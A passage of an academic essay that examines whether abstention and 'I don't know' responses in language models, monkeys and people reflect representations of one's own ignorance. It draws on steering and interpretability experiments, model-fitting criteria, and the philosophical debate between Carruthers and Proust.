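| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 82% |

If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, the two columns would be the same. But when its confidence was 80% and it was told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, it abstained half the time. This makes it doubtful that GPT-4o compared an accurate estimate of its chances with the number in the prompt. However, the people in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment also answered less often than the payoffs called for, and they presumably had some idea of how likely they were to be right.

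The wording of the prompt also mattered. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the instruction that worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a Llama model from their analyses because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore show how models abstain once a prompt gets them to, and show less about how they behave without such a prompt.

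### Steering confidence or the tendency to answer

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations in a direction meant to represent high confidence, or in the opposite direction. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

This shows that the direction affects abstention, but it may not represent confidence. In the researchers' two-stage account, a model abstains with probability

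P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

where T is the threshold and τ determines how gradual the change is. Only the difference between C and T matters. Raising confidence by 0.2 on every question has exactly the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.2, so the abstention rate can't show which of the two has changed.

The way the researchers built the direction makes this worse. They used questions from the second phase that Gemma had answered correctly, and calculated the margin between its confidence in its best answer and in abstaining. They then took the average activations for 25 questions with a large margin and subtracted the average for 25 with a small one. In the large-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the small-margin group, it was 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining. A direction from one group to the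 other would affect abstention even if Gemma had no estimate of whether its answers were right.

A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering and 26% to a change in Gemma's rule for abstaining. But the shift in confidence is a change in the same margin. Since Gemma abstains when the option to abstain has the highest score, a change in that margin is almost a change in abstention itself, so it can't explain much about why abstention changed.

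The steering had a large effect on how often Gemma answered, but the accuracy of its answers suggests that which ones it withheld depended only loosely on whether they were right. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If the steering changed only which answers Gemma withheld, and not the answers themselves, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. That is only about nine points below the accuracy of the answers it gave under the push towards low confidence.

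To separate confidence from the tendency to answer, researchers could estimate the direction from trials where the model can't abstain. They could then check whether steering along it changes the model's ratings of its answers but not its forced choices.

### Ratings and token probabilities

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* bases its evidence for a second signal on verbal confidence. After the first phase, each model saw its own answer again and rated it on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, the ratings and the token probabilities each helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the other. The ratings helped even though they were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

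The researchers say that this is consistent with a second-order account but doesn't uniquely establish one. Ratings and token probabilities could both be imperfect measurements of a single internal signal. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 and each measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 2. Their correlation is then one third, close to the 0.3 to 0.4 that the researchers found. One measurement explains 33% of the variation in the signal, and the average of the two explains 50%. Using both would therefore predict anything that depends on the signal better than using either alone.

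If there were only one signal, any information the ratings add to the token probabilities should help predict both correctness and abstention. Kumaran (2026) tested this with eight models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to send a user that answer or "I don't know".

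The ratings' AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the decision to abstain than for predicting whether the answer was right. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. The gap for the ratings isn't surprising in itself, because if a model abstained whenever its rating was below a cut-off, the rating would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly.

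Kumaran also removed from the ratings everything they shared with token probabilities. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). A single signal would not easily explain both results. The four models that reasoned first showed a similar gap between abstention and correctness, but their comparison with token probabilities is weaker because these models' uncertainty is spread across the written reasoning.

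Kumaran concludes that a rating mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. But the extra part of the rating could also be a poor estimate of whether the answer is right. A student may be more confident in her answers about subjects she likes without being more accurate. Her confidence is still an estimate of whether she is right, though it is partly based on how much she likes the subject. Familiar cues similarly influence people's "don't know" responses.

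Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after an answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) and, less accurately, whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.66). Adding a direction derived from verbal confidence to the activations at this point in the first phase also changed how often Gemma abstained later. This is better evidence than steering with the margin, because Gemma had no option to abstain in the first phase. But if a confidence rating partly measures readiness to stand by an answer, a direction derived from it may too.

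### A rating prepared before anyone asks for it

A model might work out its confidence rating only when someone asks for one, or it might evaluate its answer as it finishes writing and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for the second possibility, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the line break right after the answer. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later.

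They changed the activations at the line break in several ways:

- When they added a direction for high or low confidence there, Gemma's ratings rose or fell. The same intervention on the next token had no effect.
- When they scrambled the answer, the ratings dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought them part of the way back.
- When they replaced the activations at the line break after a high-rated answer with those from a low-rated one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-rated answer had much less effect.

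The third result shows that the line break holds more than a copy of the answer. If it held only a copy, activations from any other question should have been about equally disruptive.

The researchers then cut particular links between tokens. When they stopped the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, the rating changed on about 10% of trials, no more often than in a control condition. When they cut its link to the line break, the rating changed on about 21% of trials. Cutting that link had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information travelled through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues think that retrieval from the line break is the main route to a rating but not the only one.

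The stored signal contains more than a summary of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Interventions on the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. This result counts against the simplest first-order account, in which the model reads the rating from the same state that selects the answer.

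But selecting an answer and evaluating it may be easier to separate in some tasks than in others. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used multiple-choice questions, and activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's later ratings. The options were in the prompt, so Gemma could have evaluated them before it picked one. With an open question, it has no complete answer to evaluate until it has written one.

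Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That makes it second-order in Fleming and Daw's sense, but it doesn't need to refer to the model. In the experiment, the answer was part of the prompt, and the activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they would have been identical if a person had typed the same answer there. The signal could therefore mean something like *this answer doesn't fit this question*, without identifying the answer as the model's own.

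### Catching a mistake

Error detection is a harder test for first-order accounts. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed Gemma each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. After a second attempt at every question, its accuracy was 79.2%.

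The researchers argue, as Fleming and Daw do about people, that a first-order system couldn't do this. But Gemma wrote the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a name has a 0.5 probability of starting with "James" and a 0.4 probability of starting with "Robert". The most probable surname has a probability of 0.3 after "James" and 0.9 after "Robert". The model writes "James" and produces a full name with a probability of 0.15, although the most probable name starting with "Robert" has a probability of 0.36. Once the name is complete, the same evidence favours a different answer. This resembles Rabbitt's explanation of how people notice their errors.

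Token probabilities did not predict which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). They should have if most of the mistakes it caught were of the kind described above, because those mistakes would have had low token probabilities, like the surname in the example. Gemma's verbal confidence did predict the rejections (AUROC 0.74), and activations at the line break predicted them better still. So Gemma seems to have had information about its mistakes that the probability of the written answer doesn't contain.

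Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own, even when the supplied answers were plausible. Fleming and Daw's model predicts such a difference if the evidence behind an answer is correlated with the evidence used to evaluate it. A language model that wrongly associates a song with one singer will probably also accept that singer's name when it checks its answer. A wrong answer from another source is less likely to match the model's false associations.

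When the researchers scrambled the answer, Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the information at the line break while leaving the answer intact made no difference, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models naturally have a second-order confidence system, a stronger claim than the one in the abstention study. The experiments show that Gemma evaluates completed answers, but not that it has a separate store of evidence for doing so, since generating and checking an answer both draw on what it learned in training.

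Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. Neither its ratings nor its verdicts predicted which corrections would succeed, but activations at the line break did slightly, with an AUROC of 0.61. A similar test on Qwen 2.5 7B gave an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers take this to mean that the models have an internal signal of whether they know enough to fix a mistake. Such a signal would be closer to a representation of knowledge than anything else in these studies. But the activations could also predict success because they contain traces of a second candidate answer. A model with a good second candidate is more likely to correct itself, whether or not it represents that it knows the answer.

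Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate how reliably Gemma could retrieve the answer to each question. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted whether Gemma would accept its own answer. Gemma may therefore have one signal for whether it can answer a question and another for whether a given answer fits. The evidence of a separate evaluation is for the second signal, but the first matters more when someone says "I don't know" without having an answer in mind.

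### Looking for knowledge of the model itself

A signal about a question or an answer would be closer to self-knowledge if it helped a model predict its own behavior. Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking models to describe themselves. (He is not the Ackerman who studied how people opt out of questions.) He ran two kinds of experiment, one testing whether models could use their confidence that they would answer correctly, and the other testing whether they could anticipate their own answers and use that information.

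He found increasingly strong evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024. The abilities were coarse, appeared only in some contexts, and seemed different in kind from people's. Anticipating one's own answer is a more direct test of self-knowledge than judging whether an answer fits, because the right prediction depends on which model is making it. But a model might predict its answer by starting to work it out, as a person can predict what she would say about the Danube by thinking about the river.

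In concept-injection experiments, researchers change a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects the change. Because they know what they added, they can compare it with the model's answer. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 report *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*. Kumaran and colleagues cite it as evidence for some degree of introspective awareness, but leave open whether the stored confidence signal amounts to introspection in a stronger sense.

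A similar experiment on ignorance would have to change what the model knows without changing the question. Researchers could remove one fact about a well-known person from the model and ask whether it knows that fact. If it said yes and then failed to give the fact, it would be relying on the familiarity of the name. If it said no, its answer would depend on whether it had the fact, though that answer could still come from a quick search that failed.

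Developers can also train a model so that its reports match its performance. For example, they can ask "Do you know the capital of Burkina Faso?" and reward "yes" only if the model also gives the right answer when asked. Some researchers have trained models to produce special confidence tokens, and others have trained them to abstain when their sampled answers vary a lot in meaning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* warns that after such training, a model may abstain because of its internal confidence or because the question has features that were associated with abstention in training.

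One test is to train two copies of a model to report what they know, the first on the model's own record of right and wrong answers and the second on the record of a different model with about the same overall accuracy. If the first copy learns only which topics are obscure, it should predict the original model's successes hardly better than the second does. A clear advantage would suggest that it uses information about itself. Researchers could also teach the first copy a few obscure facts after this training and see whether it starts to report that it knows them. If it did, its reports would depend on what it can retrieve and not just on how rare a name is. That would be good evidence for monitoring, but successfully retrieving a fact might be enough to produce a "yes" without any evaluation of the answer.

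These results may not apply to the most capable language models of late 2026. The researchers who intervened on activations needed access to the models' internal states, so they used models with between 7 and 31 billion parameters. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the behavioural tests are also well behind the most capable ones. Ackerman found that newer models did better, which is a reason to expect different results from the latest models. A newer model might evaluate its answers more accurately, or it might have had more training in what to say about its confidence. Liu and colleagues leave open whether language models are capable of genuine metacognition or reproduce patterns they have memorised, and more accurate reports would be compatible with either.

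## Weighing parsimony and deciding what the report means

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, researchers usually recommend the simplest one. In the debate about metacognition, "simplest" can mean four things: requiring the lowest mental capacity, positing the fewest kinds of mental state, using the fewest adjustable parameters, or covering the most tasks with one process. An explanation can be simplest in one of these senses but not in another.

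### Lower capacities and fewer kinds of state

Morgan's canon, named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is the rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one explains it equally well. In this spirit, Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, argued that low-level mechanisms were enough to explain the data from existing methods. *Animal metacognition* (2014) counts explanations by learned association as failures. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, thinks such explanations work for early experiments, in which animals trained for weeks and found out at once whether each response was right. In some later experiments, the animals found out only their overall result after a set of trials, for example four, so they couldn't easily learn which response worked best for each stimulus.

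Even if an animal's choice to opt out is more than a learned habit, the animal may not be monitoring itself. Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions, but explain opting out as a response to risk. On their account, a monkey facing a display of middling density imagines pressing "sparse" and pressing "dense", expects that neither is likely to bring food, and feels better about skipping the trial.

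It isn't obvious that this is the lower capacity, because the monkey has to imagine several actions, anticipate their outcomes and compare its feelings about them. Shea and colleagues think the simplest kind of metacognition could come from ordinary reinforcement learning, through which a monkey learns to opt out in response to an internal signal that tends to accompany mistakes. It could do that without imagining anything. If we rank capacities by how much they demand of the animal, Morgan's canon may favour the metacognitive explanation.

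Counting kinds of mental state gives a different result, because a monkey that estimates risk needs only states about displays, actions and food, while a monkey that represents its own uncertainty also needs states about its own states. But this argument is weak for human adults, who already have such states. Gentner and Collins's students reasoned about what other people would remember, so explaining an adult's "I don't know" as a thought about her own memory adds no new kind of state. For a toddler or a language model, the argument is only as strong as our other reasons for doubting that it has states of this kind.

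People also appeal to parsimony when they compare species. Someone who looks into two boxes before choosing one will say she looked because she didn't know where the food was. A monkey also looks before choosing, so perhaps its behaviour deserves the same explanation. Carruthers and Williams agree that one explanation should cover both, but they think it should be first-order. People are practised at explaining behaviour by thoughts and feelings, but they are often mistaken about which of their own thoughts caused them to act. If a woman opts out and later says she felt uncertain, her report doesn't show that she was aware of her uncertainty at the time, or that the awareness made any difference. Proust argues the opposite. Similar brain areas support these decisions in humans and other animals, so she thinks it would be unparsimonious to suppose that only humans use their conscious experience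 of a task to guide them. Both sides want the same explanation for humans and animals, so we can't use this kind of parsimony to choose between them.

### One process for many tasks

Carruthers and Williams explain each kind of experiment separately. On their account, monkeys decline hard perceptual trials because they estimate a risk, and decline memory tests because they no longer have the item in mind. They look for hidden food because they are in a curiosity-like state whose content is a question, *where the food is*. Chimpanzees hurry to collect a reward after a right answer because they judge that the picture they touched was the one they saw before. Proust explains all of these behaviors with one ability, keeping track of how one's own cognitive activity is going, and claims a "much broader explanatory scope" for it.

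This can conflict with the other kinds of parsimony. Suppose a separate rule for each task needs two adjustable numbers, a cut-off and a measure of how consistently the animal applies it, while a general monitoring process needs three numbers of its own plus a cut-off for each task. For two tasks, separate rules need four numbers and monitoring needs five. For five tasks, separate rules need ten and monitoring needs eight. Separate rules are then still more parsimonious in kinds of state, but monitoring is now more parsimonious in adjustable numbers and in scope.

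Carruthers could reply that his explanations are less separate than they look, because they all draw on beliefs, desires and emotions, which we need anyway to explain why a monkey reaches for a peanut. The monitoring process may also be less unified than it sounds. It might track conflict between two possible responses in a perceptual task, and how quickly something comes to mind in a memory task. If each cue needs its own number, the monitoring explanation is no longer more parsimonious.

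Carruthers and Williams describe a 2019 study by Nicholson and others that tested whether declining trials and saying how sure one is depend on a single ability. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a task like the monkeys' and also rated their confidence in words. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic group did as well as the non-autistic group on the first task but worse on the ratings, and performance on the ratings was related to how well people could tell what others were thinking.

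Noisy measures could explain part of this. If each measure has a reliability of 0.4, a perfect link between the two abilities would produce a correlation of only 0.4. A very noisy score on the monkeys' task could also hide a difference between the groups. Taken at face value, though, the result makes it hard to give one explanation for both a monkey's key press and a person's statement about how sure she is. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the monkeys' task isn't metacognitive, but they allow that it might draw on a separate, implicit kind of metacognition.

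### What an extra parameter costs

Statisticians have turned the preference for fewer adjustable numbers into formulas. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters that the modeller fits, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The model with the lower BIC wins. An extra parameter raises the first term by ln n, so it has to raise ln L by at least half of that to pay for itself. With 1,000 trials, ln n is 6.91, and the parameter has to raise ln L by about 3.5. In other words, it has to make the data about 32 times as probable, since e^3.45 is 31.6, the square root of 1,000.

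In an experiment by Hanczakowski and colleagues, students said "don't know" more often when the cue word was unfamiliar. Two models could describe a similar experiment in which half the trials have familiar cues. One uses a single rate of "don't know" responses for all trials. The other uses a separate rate for each kind of cue, which takes one more parameter.

| Trials | "Don't know", familiar cue | "Don't know", unfamiliar cue | Gain in ln L | Gain needed |
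| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 24% | 30% | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 32% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 24% | 30% | 4.6 | 3.8 |

In the first row, the simpler model scores better even though familiarity seems to matter. In the last row, the percentages are the same, but there are enough data to justify the extra parameter. How much an extra parameter must improve the fit is also partly a matter of choice. Another common formula, the Akaike information criterion, requires a gain of only 1 in ln L however many trials there are, so it would justify the extra parameter in all three rows.

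Even if the parameter improves the fit enough to outweigh its BIC penalty, it could reflect either a faster third accumulator or the student's judgement about her own memory. If both interpretations predict the same two rates, they share one equation, with the same k and the same L. Their BIC is therefore identical, and collecting more trials won't distinguish them.

Including a representation of ignorance may not add a parameter to a model. In the accumulator with a deadline, we could insert the thought *I do not know this* between running out of time and speaking. The woman would then have an extra mental state, but the equation would not change. Conversely, a first-order model can need many parameters if the evidence leaks, the boundaries move and the deadline varies.

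BIC can help once the two interpretations make different predictions. Researchers could tell the students that the familiar words came from an unrelated list and are no guide to what they have learned. Students who reason about their own memories should then rely on familiarity less. If familiarity simply changes the speed of an accumulator, the warning should make little difference. Researchers could then use BIC to compare a model in which the effect of familiarity shrinks after the warning with one in which it stays the same. If the first model did better, the result would support only the interpretation that predicted the change, and a first-order theorist might find another explanation for the warning's effect.

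### What could make a state represent ignorance

To interpret a parameter, or the corresponding state in the head, we need a view about what makes one thing represent another. On a generous view, a state represents ignorance if it reliably varies with ignorance. The counter of failed attempts meets this standard, since it reaches its limit far more often when a person has barely learned a telephone number than when she knows it fairly well.

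But the counter varies with other things too, so covariation doesn't tell us what it means. It may fill more often when she is tired or distracted, and it varies perfectly with the number of failed attempts. We can choose between these contents by asking when the state would be mistaken. Suppose a man gives up on a colleague's name after five attempts and remembers it on the stairs. The counter was right if it meant *five attempts have failed*, but wrong if it meant *I do not know this name*, because the name was in his memory all along.

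On another view, a state represents whatever it had to track to perform the function for which evolution, learning or training shaped it. The deadline's function is presumably to limit the time spent on a question. A failure counter's function is to end searches that are no longer worth the effort, judging by how payoffs affect when people stop. Neither function requires tracking what the person knows, although knowing little is one reason a search isn't worth continuing.

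A confidence signal does better on this criterion. According to Proust, animals learn which features of their own processing are associated with success by comparing how well they expected to do with how well they did. She cites recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, where about 20% of the neurons predicted whether a choice would be right. Their activity followed the accuracy of the choice, not the expected reward. If these neurons came to control behaviour because they predict mistakes, it is reasonable to say that their activity represents *this choice is probably wrong*.

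A signal's function can still leave its content open. Meta's developers trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had got wrong. If those were mostly obscure questions, an internal signal that tracked obscurity would have earned nearly the same reward as one that tracked the model's own ignorance. We then can't tell from the training history whether the signal means *I can't answer this* or *few texts mention this*.

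The most demanding view is that a state's content depends on how the system can use it. A woman who represents that she doesn't know a phone number can plan to look it up, ask someone who is more likely to have it, explain why she hasn't called, and stop thinking she doesn't know it once someone tells her. The same state combines with different goals and beliefs to produce different actions.

Asking or searching is, on its own, weak evidence that a creature represents its own ignorance. Carruthers and Williams describe a hungry food-storing bird that searches its memory for a store, finds nothing, and begins to forage. The failed search puts the bird in a state with the content *where food is*, and that state motivates it to look until it has an answer. They say that such states are "sensitive to salient forms of ignorance, but without representing ignorance". Pigeons accept less food in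 return for finding out early whether any is coming, which shows that an animal can want information, but not that it thinks of itself as lacking information.

| State | Does it vary with ignorance? | Its likely job | What it can be used for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | The time limit doesn't, but running out of time does | Limiting the time spent | Stopping |
| Counter of failed retrievals | Yes, imperfectly | Ending searches that aren't worth the effort | Stopping, perhaps starting to look elsewhere |
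| Confidence signal | Yes, imperfectly | Predicting whether an answer is right | Declining, betting, waiting, checking again |

The confidence signal has the most uses, but they all concern the current answer or choice. A system could have all three states without being able to think that it lacks a piece of knowledge. A person might still use any of these states as evidence that they don't know something.

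The criterion of use can make representing ignorance depend on abilities that have little to do with ignorance. By this criterion, a child who thinks *I do not know* but plans poorly would seem to represent less than she does. So a failure to plan or explain is weaker evidence against representing ignorance than a success is for it.

### Carruthers, Proust and Shea

Carruthers's explanation of opting out includes what he calls a gatekeeper. As Comstock describes it, a monkey facing a middling display weakly believes that the display is dense and also weakly believes that it is sparse. The monkey strongly wants to get food and to avoid a wait. Together, these beliefs and desires give it a weak desire to press "dense" and an equally weak desire not to. The gatekeeper lets the strongest belief guide action and blocks action when rival beliefs are about equally strong. If it can't separate the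 rival beliefs in the limited time it has, it may block them all. This is close to an accumulator with a deadline, except that it compares strengths of belief instead of totals of evidence.

Justin Couchman and others objected in 2009 that the gatekeeper is itself metacognition, because it assesses the outputs of first-order thinking and changes the animal's strategy. Comstock instead compares it to the metal strips in a thermostat, which respond to a room's temperature without being conscious of it. This comparison answers a worry about consciousness, but the strips may still represent the temperature, and a gatekeeper might likewise represent the strength of a belief unconsciously.

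Carruthers and Williams have a more relevant reply, which is that their point about attention applies to monitoring as well as control. The attention system constantly checks unattended sights and memories for anything relevant, but it responds to what they are about. The comparison with the gatekeeper isn't exact, because strength is a property of the belief itself, not of what the belief is about. Whether the gatekeeper represents that property therefore depends on our view of representation. The gatekeeper's response varies with the relative strength of the beliefs, and its function is to respond to that strength, but the animal can't use the information for anything else.

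The risk account has had some success. Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie suggested that capuchins, which rarely declined hard trials in early experiments, might just be less sensitive to risk than macaques. Later experimenters gave capuchins six options instead of two, which reduced the success rate of guessing from 50% to about 17%, and the capuchins began to decline trials sensibly. This counts against the idea that they lack whatever ability the task requires, but it does not show that the ability is first-order. An animal that monitors its confidence might also act on it only when guessing becomes riskier.

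*Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* raises the different objection that people's feelings of certainty vary in ways their probability estimates do not, so the estimates can't fully explain the feelings. A man who has just locked his front door might put the chance that it is locked at 99.9% and still feel unsure enough to go back and check. This is a bigger problem for an account of what uncertainty feels like than for an account of why monkeys skip trials.

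Carruthers thinks that people work out their own thoughts much as they work out other people's, by interpreting behaviour, feelings, mental images and inner speech. Carruthers and Williams argue that if monkeys could already monitor themselves, evolution should have made humans very good at it, because humans depend so heavily on learning and on negotiating with others. But people judge their own thinking rather poorly, learn to do so late, and differ between cultures. The argument is weaker against the claim that there is a modest signal about the task at hand, since people's errors might come from interpreting that signal or putting it into words.

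*How does metacognition work?* points out that, on Carruthers's view, a person can judge that she is uncertain about something only by turning mind-reading on herself and forming a thought about her own thought. So although Carruthers explains opting out by first-order states, he holds that judgements about one's own knowledge require representing one's own mind. He could accept that a person's considered statement that she doesn't know depends on such a representation, and still deny that her decision to skip a question does.

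In Proust's account of procedural metacognition, the feeling that guides action is conscious, so an animal or person can weigh it against expected gains and losses. Proust cites an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for right answers and lost all of them after a mistake. Before classifying a display, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but it then had to wait and still classify the display. The monkeys often cashed in when they were uncertain. A dislike of hard displays can't explain this, because cashing in didn't let them avoid the display.

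Estimated risk can explain it, though. A monkey with six tokens and a 60% chance of being right would keep 3.6 of them on average if it didn't cash in. It needs to estimate the danger, but the estimate could be about the display and the tokens. Proust also cites infants of 12 and 18 months who pointed to one of two boxes and then searched in it for a toy they couldn't reach. How long they persisted depended on both whether they had chosen correctly and how long they had waited before choosing. Proust argues that if memory strength explained their persistence, it would depend only on the wait. But memories can differ in strength after the same wait, and a stronger memory would make an infant both more accurate and more persistent.

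Proust's best argument is therefore still that one kind of evaluation covers so many tasks. Carruthers replies that if sensitivity to one's own ignorance is enough for metacognition, the notion becomes trivial, since other systems, such as the one that controls movement, also monitor themselves. Proust answers that metacognition regulates activities with an informational goal, such as remembering, and produces conscious feelings that the agent can use or disregard. The agent has no such choice when the brain automatically gives more weight to sight than to touch. This answer avoids the triviality, but it makes her view harder to test on anything that can't describe its feelings, and harder still on a language model, because nobody knows whether it has any.

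Proust also presses Carruthers on his questioning states. She asks whether a curious animal detects only that an answer is missing or compares its level of uncertainty with a threshold. If there is a threshold, she thinks, these states may involve the kind of monitoring she describes. The two would then disagree mainly about whether to call it metacognition.

Shea and colleagues accept more representations than Carruthers does, but they also exclude most control processes. On their definition, a process is metacognitive only if it uses a representation of a property of a cognitive process. The second of their two systems, which relies on working memory, makes information about these properties available for report and works out what it means and what to do about it. Sometimes the system has to infer this information from several weak cues.

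Shea and colleagues suggest that the second system evolved to help people act together. Suppose two people repeatedly judge which of two animals passed by. Each time, one of them has a good view and a 90% chance of being right, while the other sees nothing and guesses. Who has the good view varies. They will be right 70% of the time if they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, but 90% of the time if the one who saw nothing says "I don't know" and lets the other decide. Shea and colleagues predict that in a new joint task, stopping people from telling each other how sure they are should harm their performance in a way that stopping them from describing the task itself would not.

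Comstock wonders why anyone should call this metacognition and not communication. The example gives that question some force, because the person with the bad view could say "I don't know" just because neither answer gained a lead over the other, and the partner would benefit equally. The second system adds flexibility. For instance, it could let the partners agree in advance who should decide when both are unsure. Shea and Frith, in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, go further and argue that any information the brain makes widely available needs a metacognitive component to be useful. If so, many ordinary conscious thoughts already carry some measure of their own reliability, and positing one for "I don't know" adds no new kind of state. But attaching a measure of reliability to a thought is less than thinking that one doesn't know something.

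### Representing something one lacks

*Ignorance matters* (2021) challenges the idea that anyone who can represent knowledge can also represent ignorance, because agents who can reason about knowledge often fail tests about ignorance. It proposes that researchers study the representation of ignorance as a separate ability.

Ignorance might plausibly be harder to represent than knowledge. To think that she knows the capital of France, a woman can use the answer itself: *I know that it is Paris*. When she doesn't know a country's capital, she has no answer to use, so she has to represent the question *what the capital is* and represent it as one she can't answer. If she simply has no thought about the capital, she isn't representing her ignorance of it.

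The step may be smaller than it sounds. If Carruthers is right about curiosity, many animals already have states whose content is a question. A failed search might mark the question as *unknown*. That mark wouldn't represent the animal itself, but perhaps it wouldn't need to. People say "it's raining" without naming a place because they usually mean here. Similarly, an animal that only searches its own memory has no need to mark whose memory lacked the answer. It would need to once it had to distinguish its own ignorance from someone else's.

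Failed tests of ignorance can also have other causes, as with the children who claimed to know which toy was in the box. Still, if ignorance is harder to represent than knowledge, evidence that a toddler understands knowing doesn't show that her "I don't know" depends on a thought about not knowing.

### Expressing ignorance and reporting it

The sentence "I don't know" means that the speaker doesn't know something, whatever caused her to say it. Similarly, the message "I'm not at home" on an answering machine is about the person who lives there, although nothing in the machine has a thought about her. So we can't infer from the meaning of "I don't know" that a thought about oneself produced it. We also can't infer from a first-order cause, such as a failed search, that the sentence means only *my search has failed*. When a toddler has learned to say "I don't know" whenever nothing comes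 to mind, her words still have their ordinary meaning, and her mother can take them to mean that she doesn't know.

A person who says "I don't know" may be expressing her ignorance or reporting it. Similarly, someone who cries "ouch" expresses pain, while someone who tells a doctor that her knee hurts reports it. She expresses ignorance when it causes her to say the words, for example through a failed search. She reports it when she also offers the words as a claim about herself that could be true or false.

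What the speaker does next is often informative. If someone objects, "But you told me yesterday", a speaker who was making a claim can withdraw or defend it. She can also say "I didn't know until this morning" or "If I still don't know by Friday, I'll call", whereas "ouch" has no past tense and can't follow "if". These abilities show that she can represent her ignorance, but not that she did so when she first said "I don't know", because she may have only expressed it then and thought about it when someone objected.

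If only a claim about oneself counts as a report, the representation hypothesis is true almost by definition, because making such a claim requires representing its content. The hypothesis is worth testing only if "report" also covers words that depend on the speaker's ignorance in some other way.

The woman who is asked for a stranger's telephone number finds nothing and says "I don't know" within a second. A failed search, or an unfamiliar combination of name and number, varies with her ignorance and could produce the words on its own, so she may have expressed her ignorance without representing it. If the caller says, "But you called him last week", and she replies, "Yes, but my phone remembers the number and I don't", she is reasoning about what she knows and where the knowledge is. This second reply uses a representation of her ignorance.

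Researchers could test for the difference by having her remember digits while she answers. Shea and colleagues expect a demanding second task to interfere more with the flexible system than with the automatic one. If her quick "I don't know" persists while her explanations get worse, that would favour either a first-order cause or an automatic signal behind the quick reply. The quick reply might not persist, though, since macaques declined fewer trials when they had something else to remember.

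The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it doesn't recognise the name strongly enough to suppress its "can't answer" features. Its reply is true if it has no answer, and a user can rely on it to the extent that such replies match what the model can recall. The reply depends on whether the name is familiar, so it is not just a stock phrase.

Calling them an expression of ignorance goes slightly further, because the model can recognize a name without knowing the relevant facts, as when it credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. The "can't answer" features vary with ignorance, and training may have given them the function of preventing wrong answers. Those two criteria give some support to the view that the features represent a question as unanswerable. There is much less evidence about how the model uses them, since the experiments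 mostly measured whether it answered or declined.

Researchers could directly test whether the model can use the same features as information about itself by strengthening or weakening them in several situations. They could ask the model whether it knows Batkin's sport, offer it a search engine, or let it pass the question to another model that has read more about sport. If it can use the features this way, strengthening them should make it say it doesn't know in the first situation, search in the second, and pass on the question in the third. If strengthening them only makes it decline to answer, we don't need to interpret them as representing *I do not know this*.
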